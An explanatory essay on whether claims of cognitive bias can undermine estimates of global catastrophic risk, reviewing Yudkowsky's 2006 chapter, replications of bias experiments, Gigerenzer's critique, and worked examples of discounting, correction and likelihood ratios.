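# Can cognitive-bias arguments undermine estimates of global catastrophic risk?

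## What a bias argument claims about a risk estimate

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious harm worldwide, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an accident with new technology. Human extinction is the extreme case. Researchers estimate how probable such events are, and other people dispute their estimates. Many of these disputes are about the events themselves, but others are about the person who made the estimate. A critic might say that a researcher is drawn to stories of doom, or can't imagine a disaster she has never seen. The critic is then alleging a cognitive bias, which is a systematic, reproducible error in human judgement.

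In the book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) teaches these biases to people who study catastrophes and warns against misusing them. He imagines a novel about an asteroid that destroys modern civilisation. A reader might call the book apocalyptic and see in it the novelist's naive inability to deal with a complex technological society. This literary criticism bears on whether the novel is any good. Estimating the annual probability of a real impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record, and "no amount of literary criticism can put a number on it".

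The wording comes from an August 2006 draft. In the chapter printed in 2008, Yudkowsky added a short parenthesis saying that one must study the astronomy and the record "while avoiding the case-specific biases". In doing so, he conceded that even in his cleanest example, a person can look at the right facts and still go wrong in a predictable way.

### The basic terms

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the book that printed the chapter, defines its subject loosely. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars doesn't qualify, one that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion does, and the book sets no exact threshold between them. It treats existential risks as an especially severe subset that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. A 2022 Act of Congress, quoted in *Global Existential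 Risks* (Pielke, 2024), uses "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean only human extinction. The definitions matter in an argument about bias because two people who estimate the risk at 20% and 1% may not disagree if one means ten million deaths and the other means extinction.

A cognitive bias is a systematic and reproducible error in reasoning. Psychologists explain many biases as by-products of heuristics, quick methods of thought that usually give a good approximate answer. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people wrongly chose the first letter, because they judged frequency by ease of recall and words that begin with R come to mind more easily. Since most people make this error in the same direction, it does not cancel out over a large group as random errors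 tend to.

Direct technical analysis examines the facts, mechanisms, models and calculations that bear on the risk itself. For asteroids, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, combined a model of the near-Earth object population with Horizons, the orbit-calculation service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to calculate how often an object 140 metres across or larger hits the Earth. They found that such an impact is more likely than an individual being struck by lightning. A reader who doubts the result can question the population model or redo the calculation.

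### What an estimate rests on

Some estimates rest on frequency data. If impacts of a certain size have occurred once in a thousand years on average, with no trend, the probability of one next year is about 0.1%. Bostrom and Cirkovic give this as a case where the evidence tightly constrains the estimate. Counting still involves some interpretation. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of how researchers quantify existential hazards, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) mention a widely cited estimate of supervolcanic eruptions that volcanologists often regard as pessimistic.

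A model can substitute for a long record if people have tested it hard enough. Combinatorics gives a lottery ticket one chance in a hundred million, and Yudkowsky remarks that ticket sellers would go broke if that were wrong. Orbital mechanics is similarly well tested. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. According to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*, astronomers first gave it a little over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, raised that to 3.1% by February 2025, and ruled out an impact in April. A 4.3% chance of its hitting the Moon remained until the Webb space telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. NASA then lowered the chance to zero and predicted that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 13,200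 miles, according to Associated Press' *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026).

The estimated probability that the asteroid would hit the Earth tripled in early 2025 because astronomers had learned more about its path, which had not changed. Such a rise is ordinary. As new observations shrink the region through which the asteroid could pass, the Earth takes up a larger share of that region, as long as it is still inside. Someone watching the estimate might have wrongly attributed the rise to growing panic among the astronomers.

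Many other estimates rest on expert judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic see no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious terrorist attack with a biological agent in the next decade, so an analyst has to rely on analogy, plausibility and opinion. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with artificial intelligence. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had complained earlier that no estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the purpose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, as invaluable where historical and experimental data are limited.

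Real estimates often mix these ingredients, and a formula can hide how much of the result is opinion. Beard and colleagues describe two groups who estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

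The worst catastrophes have never happened, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, so nobody can count them, and estimates of their probability lean on judgement. That judgement is hard to check. In other fields, researchers can score experts on questions whose answers are known and give more weight to those who score better. Beard and colleagues doubt that this suits existential risk, because no one can score an expert on events without precedent. Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction this century and another gives 10%. If humanity survives the century, they will have assigned 99% and 90% to what happened, so the outcome will be only weak evidence of who forecast better. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. Near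 misses provide a little feedback, but somebody has to judge how close they came to catastrophe.

### Refutation, discount and correction

A bias argument is an argument that people should reject, discount or shift an estimate because of the psychology that produced it. Each of these responses needs very different evidence to justify it, though the accusation of bias can sound the same in all three cases.

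In a hypothetical case, a virologist estimates a 10% probability that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a billion people this century. She gives the figure three weeks after newspapers covered a laboratory leak. A critic replies that the leak was fresh in her mind, and that people overestimate the likelihood of events that come to mind easily.

If he concludes that the 10% is false, he is attempting a refutation, and the leak is not enough evidence for that. She might have said 10% a year earlier, and her reasons might be sound whatever prompted her to look for them. Refuting a probability this way is also odd, because rejecting 10% doesn't establish any other number. If the critic then acts as though the risk were nil, he is relying on his own estimate without giving any grounds for it.

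He may only mean that her figure deserves less weight, which is a discount. A simple way to picture it is a weighted average. Say that a listener thought the risk was 1% before he heard her, and had been ready to give her opinion and his own equal weight:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

The critic persuades him to cut her weight to a fifth:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

So the discount lowers his estimate. But it raises the estimate of a second listener, who started at 20%. She would have come down to 15% on equal weights, and with the same discount she ends at 18%. A discount moves people back towards what they would otherwise have believed, so it moves them towards zero only if they started at zero.

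A correction makes a stronger claim, that the estimate should move by a stated amount in a stated direction. Suppose psychologists had asked many experts for their odds just after a publicised accident and again a year later, and the odds were three times as high the first time. Dividing the virologist's odds of 1 to 9 by three would give 1 to 27, a probability of about 3.6%. But the difference between the two interviews does not show which answer was closer to the truth, since the experts may have grown complacent by the second. To find out, the psychologists would need to know how often the events occur. They have no such record for a pandemic of this kind, so they would have to take the size of the correction from other questions.

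Yudkowsky writes that when an expert calls something "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he adds that the conversion is not exact. The evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, such as which of two causes of death is more frequent, so the figure applies to catastrophes only if experts err about them in a similar way. If the expert was giving odds against a catastrophe, the correction raises its estimated probability. Bias arguments can therefore support higher risk estimates as well as lower ones.

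### Faults that are not cognitive biases

Critics also use the word "bias" for other problems. If the virologist's institute depends on grants for pandemic defence, she has a conflict of interest, which could distort her answer even if she reasons perfectly well in private. This problem needs a different remedy. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a critique of the safety case for particle colliders, Kent (2003) asked for debates that involve experts with no stake in the experiments. Disinterested experts would not have the virologist's conflict of interest, but they read the same news, so the leak would be as fresh in their minds as in hers. People also sometimes shade an estimate openly. Beard and colleagues report that Martin Hellman selected evidence so as not to seem alarmist when he estimated the probability of nuclear war, and readers can allow for a choice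 that an author has disclosed.

A statistical selection effect can arise without anyone reasoning badly. If a newspaper asked thirty virologists for a risk estimate and printed only the highest answer, readers would get a distorted picture, though each virologist may have judged well. The historical record of catastrophes has a similar gap, which Beard and colleagues discuss under the name "anthropic shadow". If a past event had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to count it, so the record can look safe even where the danger was high.

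Finally, the virologist may have made a mistake. Suppose she reached 10% by compounding an annual probability of 0.1% over a hundred years, but she had misplaced a decimal point and her source said 0.01%. The right answer is then about 1%. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that a scientific argument about risk can fail in its underlying theory, its model of the problem or its calculation. Bias or mere tiredness may cause such a failure, but someone who checks her source can correct the figure without knowing which it was.

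### Whether the facts can settle it alone

That last case suggests a strong position: psychology is irrelevant once someone has examined the facts. Yudkowsky puts it as a question: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" A bias can damage an estimate only through something in the estimate, such as an inflated input or a scenario left out. Someone who finds the defect can repair it without knowing where it came from. If a search of the whole estimate finds no defect, then any bias did no harm. Astronomers settled the question about 2024 YR4 with telescope observations, not by examining their own temperaments.

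The opposing position is that examining the facts about catastrophes always involves psychology. Somebody has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, and how far to trust a curve beyond the last data point. When an estimate rests on an expert's judgement, asking whether she is biased is like asking whether a measuring instrument is accurate. Risk modellers already treat bias this way, as part of the technical analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to estimate how much language models add to existing dangers. It collects experts' estimates through a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), with a four-step form of questioning meant to reduce overconfidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, which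 is what the critic said of the virologist.

How much an estimator's psychology matters depends largely on how completely others can check the facts behind the estimate. For an orbit, they can check nearly all of them, so the astronomers' psychology doesn't matter. A good part of the virologist's 10% is her own sense of how likely things are, which no one else can check in detail. Yudkowsky's question applies only if there are no factual errors. Nobody can establish that for an estimate like hers, and people still have to decide what to do with the number.

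## The biases in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and which way they push

Anyone who wants to correct an estimate for bias needs to know which way the bias pushes. Yudkowsky's chapter describes about ten biases, and they don't all push the same way. Some change how probable people think a catastrophe is. Others change how much people care about it or whether they act, and these give no reason to alter a probability. Yudkowsky assures sceptical readers that psychologists have already tried the obvious variations on the experiments and found the results robust. Researchers have since repeated several of the experiments, with mixed results.

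### Memory and hindsight

The mistake about the letter R comes from a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students how many Americans die each year from various causes. The students thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the papers' selective coverage.

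People have no memory of a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects them to underestimate the risk. He supports this with research on floods. People who live on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they have known as the worst that can happen. When engineers build dams, small floods become rarer and residents take fewer precautions. Average yearly damage then rises because the remaining floods are so much more destructive.

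Vivid memories of films could push an estimate of extinction risk either way. Yudkowsky complains that journalists who write about artificial intelligence bring up the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case, and he calls this "generalization from fictional evidence". A film about the end of the world could make it seem more likely. But later in the chapter he lists films among the reasons people do too little about extinction, because in films somebody usually saves the world.

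Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable to people who know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski based an experiment on a real lawsuit about a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. They asked people whether the city should have hired someone to watch the bridge, and told them to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% saw no need for precautions. Of those who also knew about the flood, 57% called the city negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski told a third group to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% of that group still called the city negligent.

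If the past looks less surprising than it was, people will expect too few surprises in the future and give too little probability to catastrophes that no one has thought of. The writer Nassim Taleb calls rare, enormous, unforeseen events Black Swans, and blames hindsight and availability for the failure to guard against them. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 per round on average, but an investor has a 36% chance of playing fifty rounds without a single loss, and would probably think it safe. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 1998 it lost more than $500 million in one day, in market conditions that its model had given a negligible probability.

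Hindsight may also push the other way after a recent disaster. American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft after the attacks of September 2001, and Yudkowsky thinks they learned too specific a lesson. Someone who learns that kind of lesson might overestimate the chance of the same disaster happening again.

The evidence for hindsight bias is weaker than the chapter suggests. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which students read about historical events. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds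 to about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

Yudkowsky's argument about catastrophes also depends on a particular kind of hindsight bias, in which people find past events too foreseeable. False memories of old forecasts wouldn't support it. In the experiment in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants misremembered their own forecasts as closer to what happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it, which is the reverse of the usual bias.

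### Detailed stories

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge how well each description fits Linda, who sounds like a feminist.

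Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters at a 1982 congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a plausible cause for the suspension. They propose that people naturally ask how likely the effect is given the cause, and that the high answer raises their estimate for the two together.

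A catastrophe estimate based on a detailed story may therefore be too high. But people may also overrate a detailed reassurance for the same reason. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says not to worry about nanotechnological war, because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading, and keep control until someone has built a defence against every possible attack. Each added step makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 48%, and people tend to overestimate such combined probabilities.

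People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there were seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 52%. Humanity could go extinct through any of several causes, including ones nobody has foreseen, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the total. The same person could therefore overestimate the probability of extinction by an engineered virus released in a particular way and underestimate the probability of extinction by any cause.

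Some critics think the Linda experiment only shows that people read the question differently from the psychologists, since "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone who is either. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,032 people. One group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and their average answer was 9.9. A second group estimated how many were "bank tellers and feminists" and averaged 18.8. A third group saw the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and averaged 19.6, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't seem to explain the result.

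However, the same participants didn't make the error about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were Republicans and artists, which is at least possible. A critic of a forecast therefore can't assume that every detailed story produces the conjunction fallacy.

Financial incentives reduce the conjunction fallacy but don't eliminate it. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins describes an experiment in which 60 people chose which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% still chose the conjunction.

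### First guesses and stray numbers

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. It can occur even when people have no emotional stake in the answer. In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triplets. The rule was that the numbers go up. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, hear that both fitted, and confidently announce the wrong rule. A triplet such as 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, but people rarely proposed one that their own rule forbade. Only 21% found the answer, and Yudkowsky reports that replications usually give about 20%.

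Confirmation bias can push a risk estimate up or down. A researcher who starts out believing that a new technology is dangerous may look only for ways it could go wrong, while one who starts out believing it is safe may check only that the known safeguards work. Both will become more confident. The bias is stronger when people care about the answer, as Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found in their experiments on political arguments.

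Anchoring can also push an estimate up or down. Tversky and Kahneman showed subjects a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 15 or 65. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 15 and 45% in the group that saw 65, and paying subjects for accurate answers made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number they have just seen and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, so they usually stop too soon.

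An expert asked whether the chance of a nuclear war this century is above or below 50% will probably give a higher estimate than if asked about 1%. An expert's own first guess can also act as an anchor, which is one of the faults in Yudkowsky's imaginary interview about an explosive called Substance P. A critic has to know what number the expert started from to say which way an anchor moved the estimate.

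Anchoring has held up best of the experimental findings in the chapter. *Ok Google* reports that Many Labs 1, a large replication project, reproduced the effect. *Online panels in social science research* describes a test in which people estimated the height of Mount Everest after seeing a high or a low number. The number influenced estimates in every online sample, though the size of the effect varied.

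Yudkowsky says that people usually deny being influenced when experiments show that they were, but this detail of his account looks less secure. *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* reports a trial in which a random wheel's effect on judgements of pain depended on people believing it had influenced them. If that holds more widely, asking an expert whether a number influenced her may be more useful than he thought.

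### Overconfidence and the lottery exception

In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, people answered general knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, by giving a range they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 of 1,000 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Other people gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values instead, and 38% of the true values still fell outside. In a second experiment, the psychologists explained the problem at length and gave people their scores. The share of true values outside the ranges dropped from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% that people had claimed.

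Overconfidence pushes estimates towards certainty. If an expert's range for a pandemic's death toll is too narrow, it probably leaves out the worst cases, and her estimate of the probability of a catastrophe will be too low. For a yes-or-no question, the direction of the error depends on which answer she is sure of. Someone who puts the odds of a disaster at a million to one against should raise her estimate, and someone who is 99.9% sure of doom should lower hers.

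Yudkowsky makes an exception for probabilities that come strictly from actuarial data or from "a precise, precisely confirmed model". His example is a lottery ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning. Anyone who "corrected" those odds for overconfidence to 20 to 1 would have to expect nearly five million winners from 100 million tickets, instead of one. Overconfidence experiments with questions about things like egg production give no reason to doubt odds calculated from the lottery's combinatorics.

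The exception covers only calculations from models that people have tested many times under the same conditions in which they use them, as with a lottery. Long-Term Capital Management had a quantitative model based on past prices, and it failed when markets did something new. Yudkowsky also says that experts who calculate a chance of one in a million are undoubtedly wrong more often than one time in a million, even when they work strictly from the calculation. No estimate of the risk of an engineered pandemic qualifies for the exception, because nobody has observed enough of these pandemics to confirm a model precisely.

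### Caring and acting

People who use the affect heuristic judge something by whether it gives them a good or a bad feeling. Finucane and colleagues found that people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had smaller benefits thought its risks were larger, even though the information had no logical connection with the risks. So people may underestimate the dangers of a technology they like and exaggerate the dangers of one they dislike. Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the most from artificial intelligence and worried about it the least. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the most from it but also worried about it the most.

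The same feelings also affect what people are willing to support, even when they haven't misjudged any probability. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate a proposal to buy airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. "Saving 150 lives" scored 10.4 on average, and "saving 98% of 150 lives" scored 13.6, though it meant three fewer survivors. Saving 98% sounds close to perfect, while people have nothing to compare 150 lives with.

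Scope neglect is a failure to care more when much more is at stake. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay in extra tax to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. A study of chlorinated drinking water found a similar pattern for human lives, with people offering only about four times as much money to prevent 600 times as many deaths.

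Scope neglect should lead people to spend too little on the worst catastrophes compared with smaller ones, but it gives no reason to expect that they will get the probabilities wrong. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 1% may be indifferent or horrified, and neither reaction shows whether the estimate is good.

Bystander apathy affects whether people respond to a danger in front of them. Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where subjects were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three subjects waited together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If each had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a person alone, the figure would have been about 98%. Subjects who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

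Bystander apathy arises partly because each person leaves the job to the others, which affects only whether they act. But people also look at each other to judge whether there is an emergency, and everyone is trying to appear calm. This could change what they believe as well. A scientist who sees that none of her colleagues are worried about a risk might conclude that it is small, while they draw the same conclusion from her. The resulting estimate would be too low. By the same reasoning, it could be too high in a group where everyone looks frightened, though Latané and Darley didn't test that.

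### Gigerenzer's "bias bias"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that many of these errors don't exist. He defines the bias bias as a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. In one of his examples, most people think that heads-heads-tails is more likely to turn up than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists have called this a fallacy because the two results are equally likely in three tosses. But in four tosses, four of the 16 possible sequences contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads, so people are right if they are thinking of more than three tosses.

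He also rejects the letter experiment. Tversky and Kahneman had asked about five consonants, all unusual in appearing more often in third place than in first. Gigerenzer and his colleagues could find no replications, so they repeated the experiment with all the consonants. They measured how many words people could think of for each letter position and how quickly the first word came. Neither measure predicted people's judgements, which followed the real frequencies fairly closely.

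Gigerenzer's criticism of the causes-of-death study matters most for catastrophe estimates. Psychologists had concluded from the study that people overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones. Gigerenzer replies that random error alone would produce this pattern. If people's guesses are noisy, the average guess will tend to be too high for a very rare cause and too low for a very common one, an effect called regression toward the mean. Anyone can test this by starting with the guesses instead and looking up the true figures. In a 2005 replication, causes that people thought killed between 10 and 100 Americans a year actually killed about 50 to 500, so on this reading people seem to underestimate rare dangers.

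A critic might want to lower an expert's already small estimate of a risk because "people overestimate rare risks". But that finding is about dangers known to be rare. The critic has only the expert's estimate, not the true size of the risk, so he should ask how low estimates usually compare with the truth. In the 2005 data, the low estimates were too low. Students' guesses about tornadoes and asthma may not be much evidence about extinction, but any correction based on them would raise the estimate.

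Gigerenzer makes much the same argument about overconfidence. People who say they are 100% sure are right about 90% of the time, but on questions that everyone gets right, average confidence is also only about 90%. Noise can produce both results. The choice of questions also matters. Psychologists liked to ask whether New York or Rome is further south, which misleads people because New York is further south but colder. In an analysis of 130 studies, average confidence exceeded accuracy when questions were selected in this way, but the gap practically disappeared when they were a representative sample.

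Some of these objections have good replies. Random error can't explain anchoring, because the wheel assigned people to groups by chance and the groups' answers still differed in a predictable direction. The same goes for the forecasters in Istanbul. On the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman anticipated the objection that psychologists were misreading sensible answers. They call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real reasoning error and should have known better. They report that their subjects' comments afterwards supported calling the conjunction judgements fallacies. Gigerenzer's case against the letter experiment therefore doesn't apply to every bias in the chapter.

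His argument about noise also matters less to someone who has to use an estimate than to a psychologist. In the research that Yudkowsky cites, people who gave odds of a million to one or more were right only 90% of the time. A listener should trust such odds less, whether the cause is systematic bias or random error. The selection of questions is a more serious problem. People will be overconfident about catastrophes if familiar cues mislead them, as in the New York question. They may not be if catastrophes are like a representative sample of questions, but nobody can say what such a sample would look like for unprecedented catastrophes.

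Gigerenzer's defence of human judgement also relies on experience. He cites an analysis of 26 studies in which people's estimates of how often words, pictures and events occur correlated at 0.73 with the real frequencies. People had met these things many times. They have no such experience of extinction, so their accuracy in these studies gives little reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

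### Biases that pull in opposite directions

A critic who has found one bias in an estimate has usually missed others. The virologist who gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic had just read about a laboratory leak, which may have raised her estimate. But she has never seen a pandemic kill a billion people, which may have lowered it. She may also have anchored on a colleague's number, which could have raised or lowered hers.

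The critic can be right about both biases and still not know whether to raise or lower her estimate, because the net effect depends on how large each bias is. Suppose that the leak multiplied her odds by some factor between 1.2 and 3, and that the lack of a precedent divided them by some factor in the same range. If the leak had the largest effect and the lack of a precedent the smallest, her odds are 2.5 times too high, and the corrected probability is about 4%. In the opposite case, her odds are 2.5 times too low, and the corrected probability is about 22%.

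The experiments don't show how much each bias would change a risk estimate. They measure effects in dollars people would pay to save birds, guesses at the percentage of African countries in the UN, or standard deviations on a questionnaire, and we can't convert these into a factor for the odds of a pandemic. There is also no theory of how the biases combine. Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies* points out that no underlying framework shows how the many named biases relate to one another. Gigerenzer counts about 175 of them on Wikipedia. With a list that long, a critic can nearly always find one that pushes in the direction he wants, so citing only that one shows very little.

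The objection is weaker where one bias clearly dominates. If an interviewer randomly split a group of experts in two, asked one half about a high number and the other about a low one, and the two halves' estimates differed by a factor of ten, it would be reasonable to blame the anchor. The interviewer could also measure the effect directly instead of inferring it from an experiment on something else.

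### From the laboratory to one expert

Even a well-established bias is a tendency found in groups. In Istanbul, each forecaster answered only one of the two questions, so none of them contradicted himself. The group that read about an invasion of Poland gave higher estimates on average, but that doesn't show which members' estimates were inflated. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students chose to bet on the worse of two dice sequences, so about a third didn't. A critic who says that a particular expert made a particular error therefore needs evidence about that expert.

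Training can make the difference larger, and an expert who has learned to avoid an error may not make it at all. Gigerenzer describes a study of 160 gynaecologists who had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Only 21% got it right at first, but 87% did after learning to restate the problem as numbers of women out of a group. In another study, students who took a two-hour course went from 10% correct to 90%, and were still at 90% three months later.

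Experts in a subject may have no training in judgement, though. Yudkowsky cites a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, all seven would miss once in 128 times. In a study of patients with coughs, doctors gave some of them an average 88% chance of pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

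A bias found in laboratory experiments is a reason to check an expert's estimate, especially if she has had no training or feedback on similar questions. To check it, a critic has to examine her reasoning. If he suspects the conjunction fallacy, he can ask her to list the steps in her scenario, give each a probability and multiply them. If the product is well below her original figure, he has found an error in the estimate and no longer needs to rely on the Linda experiment.

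## The case for answering the facts before the psychology

A critic who finds a mistake in an expert's reasoning can correct the estimate without discussing the expert's psychology. Yudkowsky argues in "A final caution", near the end of his chapter, that critics should always look for such a mistake first. He says that any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one known psychological error, so the fit can't show that the idea is false. People who know a little psychology are also tempted to use it to join disputes in which they have no technical knowledge. But the size of a risk is a fact about the world. He quotes the novelist Robert Pirsig, who said that the world's biggest fool can say the sun is shining without making it dark outside.

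He concludes that anyone who suspects someone of a psychological error should first demolish that person's "consequential factual errors". A wrong date in a report on pandemics counts as one only if the estimate depends on it.

### How much a resemblance to a bias is worth

Yudkowsky cites no experiment for his claim about uncomfortable truths, but it is plausible. A critic can attribute a vivid warning to the availability heuristic, a detailed one to the conjunction fallacy, and one its author has believed for years to confirmation bias. None of these explanations would fit a dull, vague warning that its author had only recently come to believe, but the critic could still say she had picked up the worry from her colleagues.

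The likelihood ratio measures how much such a charge is worth. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that one in ten alarms about new technologies is true, and that 90% of true alarms and 95% of false ones fit some bias. Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are true and 90 of those fit a bias, while 900 are false and 855 of those fit. A listener who learns that an alarm fits a bias knows only that it is one of these 945:

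90 / (90 + 855) = 9.5%

The probability that the alarm is true has fallen only from 10% to about 9.5%, because the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.95 or about 0.95, is close to 1. Even ten independent charges of this strength would lower the probability only to about 6%.

A more specific sign can do much more. Perhaps the author raised her estimate after a news story that contained no new information. If this is true of 20% of true alarms and 60% of false ones, then 20 true alarms and 540 false ones show the sign:

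20 / (20 + 540) = 3.6%

Here the sign is three times as common in false alarms as in true ones, a likelihood ratio of one third, so this single charge lowers the probability more than the ten general ones did. A critic who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should raise the probability. Of the alarms without the sign, 80 are true and 360 are false, so the probability rises to about 18%.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is even less favourable to the critic. If every true alarm fits some bias, and 95% of false alarms do too, then learning that an alarm fits a bias raises the probability that it is true from 10% to 10.5%.

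These percentages are invented. To find real ones, someone would have to collect old alarms, establish which were true, and ask people who didn't know the outcomes to look for the sign in each. There haven't been enough global catastrophes for that, so a researcher would have to use smaller dangers and hope that the sign worked the same way for large ones. A critic who says that a certain habit of mind is a sign of a false alarm is also making a factual claim, usually without figures to support it.

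The same calculation applies to reassurances. A worried listener can find a bias in nearly any argument that a technology is safe, and he learns just as little from finding one.

### Garreau and the speed of machine improvement

Yudkowsky gives an example from artificial intelligence. In 2005 the journalist Joel Garreau discussed how quickly a machine mind might become more capable. As Yudkowsky reads him, Garreau seems to have thought it more mature and sophisticated to imagine a slow increase than an extremely rapid one. Yudkowsky replies that the speed of the increase is a technical question, and that psychologising cannot reveal "the exact slope of that curve".

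The slope depends on how quickly a program runs out of easy improvements, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that a program takes a year to make its first improvement to itself, and that each improvement lets it make the next one in 10% less time. It will finish the twentieth in just under nine years, and the total time will never reach ten years, however many more it makes. If the easy improvements come first instead, so that each one takes 10% longer than the last, the twentieth will arrive after about 57 years. Someone might learn from experiments on software how quickly the easy improvements run out, and the answer doesn't depend on the maturity of the person who describes the scenario.

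Garreau may have had a better argument than this. By calling the slow scenario more sophisticated, he could have meant that most technologies have improved gradually and that people who know this history expect the same again. That would be evidence, but he would have to present the history and explain why it applies to a machine that improves itself. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that the rapid scenario is right, and a reader who dismissed Garreau as complacent would be making the same mistake.

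Yudkowsky thinks outsiders are tempted to argue about psychology because they can judge whether a scenario sounds naive without knowing anything about computing. His 2006 draft describes them as "sagely analyzing the psychology of the disputants" when they can't follow the dispute. He also recalls meeting a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics. The lawyer thought he needed no mathematics, because Richard Feynman had said that anyone who understands physics can explain it to his grandmother. The lawyer fell silent when Yudkowsky asked whether he would advise a friend to represent himself in court.

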